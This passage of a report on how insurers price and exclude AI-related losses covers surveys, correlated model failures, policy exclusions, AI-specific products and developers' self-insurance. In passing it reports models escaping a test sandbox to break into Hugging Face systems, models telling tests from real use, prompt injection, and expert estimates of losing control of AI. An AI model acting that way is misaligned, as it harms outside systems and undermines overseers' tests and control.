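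This makes business interruption an odd example of an unknown unknown, because an insurer that believed it had excluded pandemics had evidently thought about them. The British insurers misjudged their own policy wording, as Merck's insurers did with the war exclusion. Terrorism does not fit the label neatly either, since Trout notes that before 2001 US insurers had barely reacted to attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

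Trout's distinction is easier to apply after an event than before it. If we call a hazard "known" when insurers coped and "unknown" when they did not, the rule will always seem to hold. Hurricanes are a counterexample, because every insurer in Florida knew about them in 1992 and several still failed after Hurricane Andrew.

Better evidence supports the weaker claim that insurers manage a hazard better once they pay attention to it. Companies began selling models of terrorism risk after 2001. In the 1990s, stories about computers failing in 2000 led insurers to exclude such losses and press customers to fix their systems. Insurers protected themselves this way without having to estimate how likely the failures were.

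### Losses missing from the record

Policy limits can keep a line of insurance profitable even if insurers badly misjudge the worst events. In 1981 the nuclear liability pool would have paid at most $160 million for one accident, while the Rasmussen report's worst case included $14 billion of property damage. The pool would have lost the same amount on either a $160 million or a $14 billion accident, so its profits are not evidence of how well it judged losses above $160 million. Its maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Trout acknowledges that limits protect nuclear insurers, and that exclusions and sublimits for catastrophes help keep cyber insurance profitable.

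A good overall loss ratio can also hide poor pricing of individual customers. Suppose two firms of the same size and in the same industry each face a possible $1 million loss, with a 1% chance for the careful firm and a 5% chance for the careless one. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each $60,000. The expected loss ratio is 50%, in the middle of Trout's target range, but the careful firm pays six times its expected loss and the careless firm only 1.2 times. Neither firm could lower its premium by improving its security, because the insurer would not be able to tell that it had.

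Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do much to make AI safer. Trout says their case rests on the record of cyber insurers, who struggle to price a particular company's technological risk and rely instead on easily checked facts such as its size and industry. Trout accepts this but replies that insurers can require precautions as a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers do with a second proof of identity at login. Trout adds that even a crude price can discourage firms from expanding a risky activity too far. But insurers have to know which precautions work, and in 2022 Peterson was still hoping for hard numbers on that.

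The American nuclear insurance pool has gone further by employing engineers to inspect each plant and adding surcharges to the premiums of plants that score badly. Trout cites evidence that these scores agree with the regulator's reports. But the pool has only a few dozen sites to inspect, while US insurers have more than four million cyber policies in force.

The record may also be too short to include the losses that matter most. Suppose ordinary cyber claims use up 45% of premiums, and a catastrophe would cost ten years' premiums. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, the long-run loss ratio is 50%, which is on target. If the chance is 5%, the long-run ratio is 95%, and insurers are charging far too little. In both cases, the reported ratio is 45% in every year without a catastrophe. Nine such years in a row, the number from 2017 to 2025, would have a 96% chance of happening in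 the first case and a 63% chance in the second. After those nine years, someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should still give the second a 40% chance.

Evidence builds up faster for reactors than for cyber catastrophes, because each reactor is a largely separate test. The United States accumulated 500 reactor-years in about two decades. A cyber catastrophe could hit most of the market at once, so a year with four million policies counts as only one test of whether one will happen.

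## Why is advanced AI hard to quantify?

The frequency and cost of AI losses depend on the kind of loss. The same model could run a chatbot that misstates a refund policy and one that helps a terrorist design a virus, but an insurer would learn almost nothing about the risk of such a virus from a thousand refund claims.

### Three classes of AI loss

*Routine errors* are frequent and mostly small. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could fly first and claim a bereavement discount later. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Insurers have long records of similar human mistakes. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's, compares relying on AI with relying on junior staff for tax calculations or legal research, and suggests that the main difference may be scale. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI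 transformation* argues more broadly that new technologies mostly reshape and amplify old risks.

*Shared failures* cause losses at many firms in the same period. A joint study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen used the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as its example, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). The update disabled about 8.5 million devices and had no direct connection with AI. The use of an example from ordinary software suggests that AI has not yet caused a shared loss on that scale.

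*Societal disasters* include mass-casualty weapons built with AI's help, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Nobody has a loss record for these. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Most of that loss would come from people's reactions to the disaster, which are at least as hard to predict as the disaster.

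| Class | Evidence on probability | Evidence on size |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | Surveys of firms and underwriters, few claims | Individual court awards, records of human mistakes |
| Shared failures | Tests of whether models make the same mistakes | Software outages without AI, scenarios |
| Societal disasters | Expert opinion | Scenarios |

The worst AI losses seem to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with lawsuits in 2025 and 2026 over deaths and over the unauthorised practice of law. They argue that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, are gaining capability faster than reliability, even though their accuracy on tests keeps improving. But the worst loss on record would probably have grown anyway, because far more people now use AI, and more use creates more chances for an extreme loss even if the risk from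 each use stays the same.

### What underwriters and customers know

In April 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association sent its members 31 questions about AI losses and 65 scenarios, and let them choose the scenarios they knew about. By the end of September it had collected 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Most scenarios drew too few answers to analyse, so the association reported only four. It scored each for viability, which mainly reflects whether customers already use AI in that way, and for magnitude, the share of a typical policy limit that a loss might use up. It then multiplied the two scores. The number of respondents in the table is inferred from the published percentages.

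| Scenario | Respondents | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Overall (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a client wrong advice | 19 | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction halts a firm's systems | 8 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 11 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Firm recalls a product that AI designed or made | 6 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

(For wrong advice, the association also gives slightly lower scores elsewhere, 2.73 for viability and 10.37 overall.)

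The overall score is not an expected loss, because a viability of four does not mean a loss is twice as likely as one with a viability of two. Magnitude is capped at the limit of a single policy, so a failure at a thousand firms would score no higher than the same failure at one. We can therefore learn about routine errors from the survey, but very little about the other two classes. Opinions also varied widely within the small groups. Of the eight people who considered the system failure, three expected a loss of less than 15% of the policy limit, two thought it could reach half the limit, and two the whole limit.

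In the Lloyd's survey of underwriters, only 18% of all responses called customers' management of AI risks inadequate. Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with another survey, in which one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The comparison is loose because the Lloyd's survey covered all kinds of AI. But the underwriters had little evidence for their answers. Many found the questions hard to answer because they could not always tell whether a customer used AI, and they had hardly any claims to examine.

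Customers know more about their own use of AI. In February 2025 the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, surveyed 600 businesses about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The sample included 100 businesses from each of the six largest insurance markets. Jia and colleagues report that 34.7% had experienced or heard of inaccurate or misleading output in their organisation, and 28.7% reported inconsistent answers. More than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, a result that Jia and colleagues call surprisingly high. Over 60% of medium and large firms believed they already had such cover.

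These figures don't give an insurer a loss rate. A firm that has "experienced or heard of" an error may have had one error in ten tasks or one in a million, and the survey measured failures on a scale from "not severe" to "very severe" rather than by their cost. Every respondent already used generative AI and had recently bought or renewed insurance, so the sample leaves out more cautious firms. The survey also found higher demand for cover among firms that had suffered severe failures, which is a warning sign of adverse selection.

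Jia and colleagues also judged generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk. The only outright failures were among the five actuarial criteria, which concern losses and the information gap between buyer and insurer. They rated the obstacles to affordable premiums, adequate limits, public acceptance and legal clarity as less serious. They describe these ratings as subjective. They expect losses to become frequent enough for analysis in the medium term. More claims would help insurers estimate the average loss but would not reduce the largest possible loss.

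### Models change faster than claims arrive

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and 512-fold in three years. A lawsuit can easily take that long, so an insurer that waits for claims to settle will have good data on agents that are no longer used. Old car crashes remain a fair guide to new ones because drivers and roads change slowly, even though car models change too.

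How much businesses use AI also changes quickly. Their spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Suppose over a year agents make half as many errors per task, firms give them four times as many tasks, and the average error costs twice as much because the tasks matter more. Total claims then rise fourfold (½ × 4 × 2), even though the agents have become more accurate. An insurer that sees only the total cannot tell which of the three factors changed, or which will change next.

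Insurers usually approach a new hazard by selling policies with low limits and expanding coverage as data arrive. Trout and colleagues conclude that this will not work for frontier AI. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic for routine errors, because insurers could raise prices once claims rise, as they did with ransomware.

### Why changing provider does not make risks independent

An insurer could try to limit shared failures by spreading its customers across AI providers. Suppose it has 900 customers who would each claim $1 million if their AI failed badly, and each provider has a 1% chance of such a failure each year. The table shows the capital the insurer needs under the one-in-200 rule.

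| Where the customers' AI comes from | Chance that all 900 claim | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | $900 million |
| Three providers that fail independently | 1 in 1 million | $300 million |
| Three providers with a shared weakness | At least 0.6% | $900 million |

In the last row, a weakness that all three providers share accounts for 0.6 percentage points of each one's 1% chance of failure, which is enough to cancel the whole benefit of using three.

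Zurich and St. Gallen published their study in November 2026 to warn about this kind of mistake. They interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September. The study distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration means that many firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. It can be hard to see because separate products may run on the same underlying model or cloud service. Correlation means that systems with no common provider still fail alike because they learned from similar data or use similar decision logic. They may all keep running normally while making the same bad decision.

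The researchers sort AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

- limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance could in principle cover
- losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where liability or the path to the decision is unclear
- systemic risks whose causes and scale people can hardly determine in advance.

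A risk can move between zones as firms adopt AI more widely or get better at recovering from failures. An insurer can use the zones to identify what kind of problem it has, but not how large it is. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the researchers did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees worked for the insurer that helped publish the results.

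The European Central Bank shares the concern. Its research, published the same month and covered in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, found that banks and asset managers could face shared risks from the same AI technology even when they use it for different tasks.

Test results give some idea of how much models' mistakes overlap. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between them was 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero, so the models mostly failed together because some questions are hard for all of them. The groups of models that did fail together hardly matched the companies that made them. In a separate stress test with severely conflicting instructions,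 joint failures became 4.3 times as common.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a firm uses a second model to check the first, both struggle with the same cases, and the check tends to fail where the firm needs it most. An insurer also needs to know whether the same hard case will reach many customers at once. Accountants get odd tax questions on different days, but a sudden change in tax law reaches all of them in the same week. Zinner also measured wrong answers, not losses, and a provider's outage would still cut off all its customers even if its models made very different mistakes.

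### Attackers and the system's own behaviour

Cyber insurance mostly deals with outside attacks. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to Jia and colleagues' work, notes that insurers have fairly well-established ways to rate a firm's defences, often using public data. Biased or invented output, however, comes from the AI product itself, and most of the information needed to judge that risk stays inside the company.

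Accidents should rise roughly in line with use, but attacks depend on what criminals want and can do, and one new model can change that within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. An attacker with such a model could break into systems that seem safe based on last year's claims, but a defender could use it to repair the same flaws first. Claims could go up or down, depending on who gets access and how quickly firms install the repairs. For similar reasons, Jia and colleagues leave open whether generative AI raises or lowers business risk overall.

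Some losses are caused by both an attacker and a weakness in the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email, and the system follows them. The loss depends on how often attackers try and how susceptible the model is. An insurer that records the claim only as a cyberattack loses the information about the model.

### Who will be liable

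A liability insurer pays only if its customer is legally responsible, so it has to predict how courts will rule as well as how the technology will behave. Suppose an insurer knows exactly how risky an AI agent is: it has a 2% yearly chance of causing $5 million of harm to outsiders, or an expected harm of $100,000 a year. The insurer's expected loss could still be anywhere from $10,000 a year, if courts would hold the firm using the agent responsible in one case out of ten, to $90,000, if they would do so in nine cases out of ten.

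Jia and colleagues describe several open questions about liability. When an agent acts on its own, the responsible party could be its developer, the business that deployed it, or the user. US courts are still working out what standard of care applies to software. Developers' contracts usually include waivers that leave liability with the business that serves the customer.

Legal uncertainty can also make claims correlated. If an appeal court holds one firm responsible for its AI agent's mistakes, the expected cost of every similar policy rises at once, including policies the insurer sold years earlier.

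### Substitutes for claims data

*Incident databases* collect reports of things that went wrong, whether or not anyone filed an insurance claim. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records with public ones. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like NASA's for aviation. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, as they were for reactors. The databases' main weakness is that they count failures but not uses. If reported incidents rise from 400 to 600 while use triples, the rate per use has halved. Trout and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage. But reporting habits also change, and journalists are more likely to notice a dramatic failure than an expensive one.

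Insurers can use *test scores* to estimate future losses instead of relying on records of past ones. An insurer can run an AI system on thousands of sample tasks before it sells a policy, much as cyber insurers hire people to try to break into a customer's network. Trout and colleagues propose using the scores in place of claims data to set prices, and Munich Re already prices one AI product from the model's error rate.

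Tests measure frequent errors much better than rare ones. If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. A firm that runs it a million times a year could then have 1,000 failures. The test tasks may also differ from the real ones, and a model may notice the difference. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed that leading models could often tell a test from real use. Even a perfect test would measure only how often a system fails, so the insurer would still have to estimate what each failure would cost.

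*Quantitative risk models* break a disaster into steps and put a number on each. A simple one for criminals who use AI might be:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

If attackers make 200 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If tests show that a new model doubles the attackers' chance of success, the estimate rises to $200 million. Breaking the estimate into parts lets people argue about one number at a time and see which precaution would help most.

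The errors also multiply. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $4 million to $2.7 billion. A model also leaves out any route to disaster that its builders did not think of. The Rasmussen report used this step-by-step method for its apparently optimistic estimates of reactor accidents. Reactor engineers had detailed plans of the machine, but no plan shows the failures that emerge when many AI agents interact, which Trout and colleagues want AI catastrophe models to include.

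### Expert estimates of catastrophe

For societal disasters, the only direct way to get probabilities is to ask people. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reported on a 2022 tournament between subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their reasons at length.

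The last column spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers. This is only a rough guide, since few respondents would expect the risk to stay constant.

| Respondents | Event | Median estimate | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 1 in 3,600 |
| AI experts | The same | 12% | 1 in 610 |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 |
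| AI experts | The same | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |
| Sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 |
| Worried group | The same | 20% | 1 in 350 |

The worried group's estimate is 167 times the sceptics'. Discussion barely narrowed the gap from the starting medians of 25% and 0.1%. Each group had read the other's best arguments, so the difference is unlikely to come from one side's ignorance of the evidence. An insurer could not settle the disagreement by averaging either, since the ordinary average of the two estimates is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

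The wording of a question also changes the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. People made the same error about the Californian earthquake and the flood. Only about 15% of the researchers they contacted responded, and being an expert on how AI works does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

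All three exercises took place before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how experts have reacted to models such as Mythos Preview. They also covered events much larger than those that could ruin an insurer. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people. An insurer or a finance ministry would want to know the chance of an AI disaster that costs $10 billion or $500 billion, which the exercises did not cover.

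## Who covers AI losses today, and on what terms?

Most insurance against AI losses is still silent cover, inside ordinary liability, professional and cyber policies that do not mention AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated in July 2026 that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. The underwriting company sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if buyers doubt their existing policies. Insurers have started preparing to remove silent AI cover, as they did with silent cyber cover, and a small market in explicit AI policies has opened.

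### Verisk's three exclusions

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also pays for a few other wrongs, such as defamation, that insurers call personal and advertising injury. Verisk, the data company that owns the Insurance Services Office, wrote three optional clauses that, from January 2026, remove some of this cover. Insurance Journal gives Verisk's description of them.

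| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the shop's general liability policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer would not pay. It would pay if the policy had CG 40 48 instead, because that form doesn't exclude bodily injury. If the chatbot falsely accused a rival shop of fraud, either form would remove the cover. If the chatbot gave bad advice that only cost the customer money, neither form would matter, because general liability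 policies don't normally cover purely financial harm.

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses" such as text, images or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US agents' association Big “I”. A program that only steers a robot arm probably falls outside this definition. A program that scores job applicants is harder to classify, since a score might count as a response. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

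### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The US insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader clause that excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The clause is for three other kinds of policy: directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers executives sued over how they ran a company; errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes; and fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans.

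Unlike Verisk's forms, this exclusion isn't limited to generative AI. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that a third party's content came from AI, or has inadequate AI procedures. Because it applies to alleged use, Allen argues, the insurer can invoke it if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved.

Suppose shareholders sue a company's directors over a bad acquisition and mention that the directors' bankers used a chatbot to help value the target. The insurer could cite the exclusion even if the chatbot's figures were correct and the directors paid too much.

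No leading court case yet shows how judges will read these exclusions. Courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, which helped Merck after NotPetya. This may help policyholders less here, because Berkley's wording is very broad but not obviously unclear.

### Permission to exclude, and actual use

Insurers in most US states file new policy wording with the regulator before they use it. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all have put them into effect.

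AIG is the clearest case of an insurer that has only sought permission to use an exclusion. It told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase, but it says it has no current plans to use the exclusion. Allen's list of filers also includes Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and Tokio Marine. We cannot tell from a filing alone whether any of them has changed a customer's policy.

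There is firmer evidence that other AI exclusions are in use. Big “I” reports that Berkley has rolled out its absolute AI exclusion and that some surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks under looser rules on policy wording, already exclude AI.

George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance seller Testudo, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's forms immediately. In mid-2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that the number may not be clear until more policies come up for renewal.

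An insurer may file an exclusion long before it wants to use it. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such an exclusion a "back-pocket tool". Some states let an insurer use an exclusion if the regulator doesn't object within a set time after filing, so filing early starts the waiting period sooner. Underwriters can then apply the exclusion only to customers who worry them.

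Regulators have rarely rejected insurers' filings. Allen puts the approval rate at more than 80%. Insuraviews, a firm that analyses these filings, found a rate of just over 41% between January and 21 April 2026, with outright refusals below 1%. The two approval rates may be compatible, because the remaining 58% or so may still have been awaiting a decision in April. In that case, regulators had approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. When they objected, it was usually because the wording was too broad, lacked a proper definition of generative AI, removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer in court, or conflicted with new state laws on AI.

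Insuraviews also found that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and that about 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of an underlying policy. Suppose a retailer has a $2 million general liability policy and $25 million of excess cover above it, and only the excess insurer excludes AI. If the retailer's chatbot causes an injury and a court awards $10 million, insurance pays $2 million and the retailer pays $8 million. Businesses can therefore lose cover for large AI losses while they are still covered for small ones.

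### What ordinary policies still cover

Cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover for AI losses, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*. Many cyber insurers treat AI as a new way to commit familiar crimes, such as stealing data or tricking an employee into sending money. Some have added clauses confirming that they cover deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's face or voice. Cyber policies are less useful when an AI system's own output harms someone.

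Some insurers now refuse to cover AI output under technology companies' E&O policies, while others expressly cover a list of AI errors. The broadest exclusions have appeared in D&O insurance and in employment practices insurance, which covers claims such as discrimination. Insurers can also reduce cover without excluding AI outright, by capping AI losses with a sublimit or narrowing a definition that the customer is unlikely to check.

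Allen reproduces a Geneva Association chart that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are marked as available, nine as limited and 90 (80%) as excluded. That share makes cover look scarcer than it is, because insurers sell separate policies for separate problems, and even a well-insured hazard would be excluded from most of them. Patent infringement, for example, belongs in a specialist intellectual property policy, so its exclusion from the other seven types does not show the retreat from AI that Allen sees in the chart.

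Gaps can still open between policies. If a company's AI hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, their discrimination suit would fall under employment practices insurance. A shareholder suit against the directors for hiding the problem would fall under D&O, and a claim against the tool's developer would fall under the developer's technology E&O policy. Fenwick points out that cover may depend on how the plaintiffs frame their complaint, and each of these insurers can write a different AI exclusion.

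AI agents also create a problem with policy wording. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs then advised security chiefs to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". A policy that defines a user only as an employee or contractor may not cover the actions of a company's own AI agent.

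### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover expressly insures against a named hazard. A few insurers now sell it for AI, often through agencies that design and sell the policies while other insurers pay the claims.

| Product | Who pays the claims | What it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Needs a measurable target |
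| Armilla | Lloyd's syndicates of Chaucer and Axis | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | $25 million limit per customer |
| Testudo | Insurers at Lloyd's | Claims over AI output, including injury, property damage, financial loss, defamation and copyright | Not sold to AI developers and vendors |
| AXA XL cyber add-on | AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |

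The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers the highest limit Allen reports, $50 million per customer. Its policyholders include the voice-software company ElevenLabs. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. China's state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for copyright and reputational claims.

Munich Re and Testudo use different triggers. If a lender and Munich Re agree that a mortgage-screening tool should make errors in no more than 2% of cases, and the rate rises to 5%, the insurer can measure the failure directly, without waiting for a lawsuit. Testudo's policy applies when somebody brings a claim against the customer, so its cost also depends on the courts. The performance trigger avoids much of that legal uncertainty, but a tool's error rate might never reveal the risk of a rare disaster.

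Neither Allen nor Big “I” mentions a clause in these products that excludes failures affecting many customers at once. Without such a clause, an insurer that covers 200 customers for up to $25 million each could owe $5 billion if a model they all used failed and every customer's losses reached the limit.

Insurers can reduce this accumulation risk by choosing their customers. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. This avoids many customers who could suffer losses at the same time, though Allen notes that the excluded companies are also the ones most likely to need the cover. Testudo, by contrast, declines developers and expects to sell to firms that build other companies' AI into their operations. Since three providers supply most of the models that businesses use, many of Testudo's customers probably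 depend on the same providers.

### Reinsurers before the January renewals

In early December 2026, it was still unclear how far reinsurance contracts renewing on 1 January would exclude or limit AI losses. Reinsurance brokers and executives had said more about the danger than about the terms they would accept.

Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, said in February that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A reinsurer that takes a share of those policies also takes a share of their silent AI cover. In June another broker, Gallagher Re, complained that insurers cannot judge what developers' strongest models can do because developers limit access to them. It also found that the typical time from the disclosure of a software flaw to an attack using it had fallen from over two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

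The head of Arch, which sells both insurance and reinsurance, was less pessimistic about one such model, Anthropic's Mythos. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic's Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market*, the Arch chief warned that Mythos could make cyber losses faster, larger and more systemic, but said it would not necessarily make cyber insurance unviable.

If reinsurers excluded AI in January, primary insurers could follow faster than they did with terrorism in 2002, because many already have an approved AI exclusion ready to use.

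### What frontier developers can buy

The companies that build the most capable models need far more cover than insurers offer them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance sector did not yet have enough capacity for model providers and could not afford to pay if one provider's mistake caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

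The cost of a single lawsuit can exceed such a limit. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times the higher figure for OpenAI's cover. Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of the settlement from its own funds.

Developers therefore largely insure themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to cover its own risks. A captive can buy reinsurance, which may bring in outside money. Without that money, as Allen says, it only divides up the owner's balance sheet. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then lost a $1 billion lawsuit, OpenAI would still bear the whole loss.

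Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that spends $200,000 a year on OpenAI's models and loses $5 million because of them could recover at most $200,000 under these terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against infringement claims. For most other losses, the customer has to rely on its own insurance, which may now exclude AI.

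Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned public share offering, warns that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The prospectus also refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

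The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's IPO warning about catastrophic AI risk "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*). Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors and officers (D&O) insurance and some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

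The warning is not an estimate of how likely such a disaster is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so they have reason to include remote ones. They also have reason to sound reassuring, because they want to sell shares. The blogger Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. In principle, it could pay for losses that no insurer would accept, but it had not set the money aside for victims. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and a disaster bad enough to produce enormous claims would probably damage its business too.

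### The dispute over the retreat

Marsh, one of the largest insurance brokers, opposes sweeping AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said on 15 October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI is often only one contributor to a familiar kind of loss, and that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI's contribution from the rest. For example, an engineer might use AI to draft a calculation, check it badly, and approve a beam that is too weak. An insurer would treat this as the engineer's mistake under an ordinary professional policy, but could call it an AI loss under a policy with an absolute AI exclusion.

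Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in broad cover and undisputed claims. Its practical objection still seems right for the widest exclusions. It is weaker against CG 40 48, which removes cover for only one category of harm, and only when that harm arises from generative AI.

Allen argues more broadly that insurers' retreat will slow the spread of AI, because many companies would treat an activity they cannot insure almost as if it were illegal. In Allen's view, insurers have often acted as unofficial regulators by covering customers who take precautions, but most are limiting AI use by withdrawing cover instead. Small firms would suffer most because they have little money to absorb a loss and little power to negotiate with AI providers.

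AI exclusions could delay AI projects, as the terrorism exclusions of 2002 delayed construction, if lenders or large customers started to insist on AI cover. We cannot yet tell from adoption figures how firms would act without cover. A consultants' report that Big “I” cites found that 95% of US companies used generative AI, but it came out before Verisk's exclusions took effect, and firms had adopted AI quickly while silent cover was common.

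Allen also contrasts the United States with China, where four government agencies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. Chinese technology insurance premiums reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. That growth came before the guidelines, and it doesn't measure whether insurance led more firms to use AI.

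Insurers defend AI exclusions by saying that they cannot carry a risk for which they collect no premium. Lam argues that exclusions help keep cover available, because an underwriter who could not exclude the AI risk might refuse the customer. A hardware shop may prefer liability insurance that excludes its chatbot to having no liability insurance. But insurers charged nothing extra for silent AI cover, so they have no obvious reason to lower the premium when they remove that cover.

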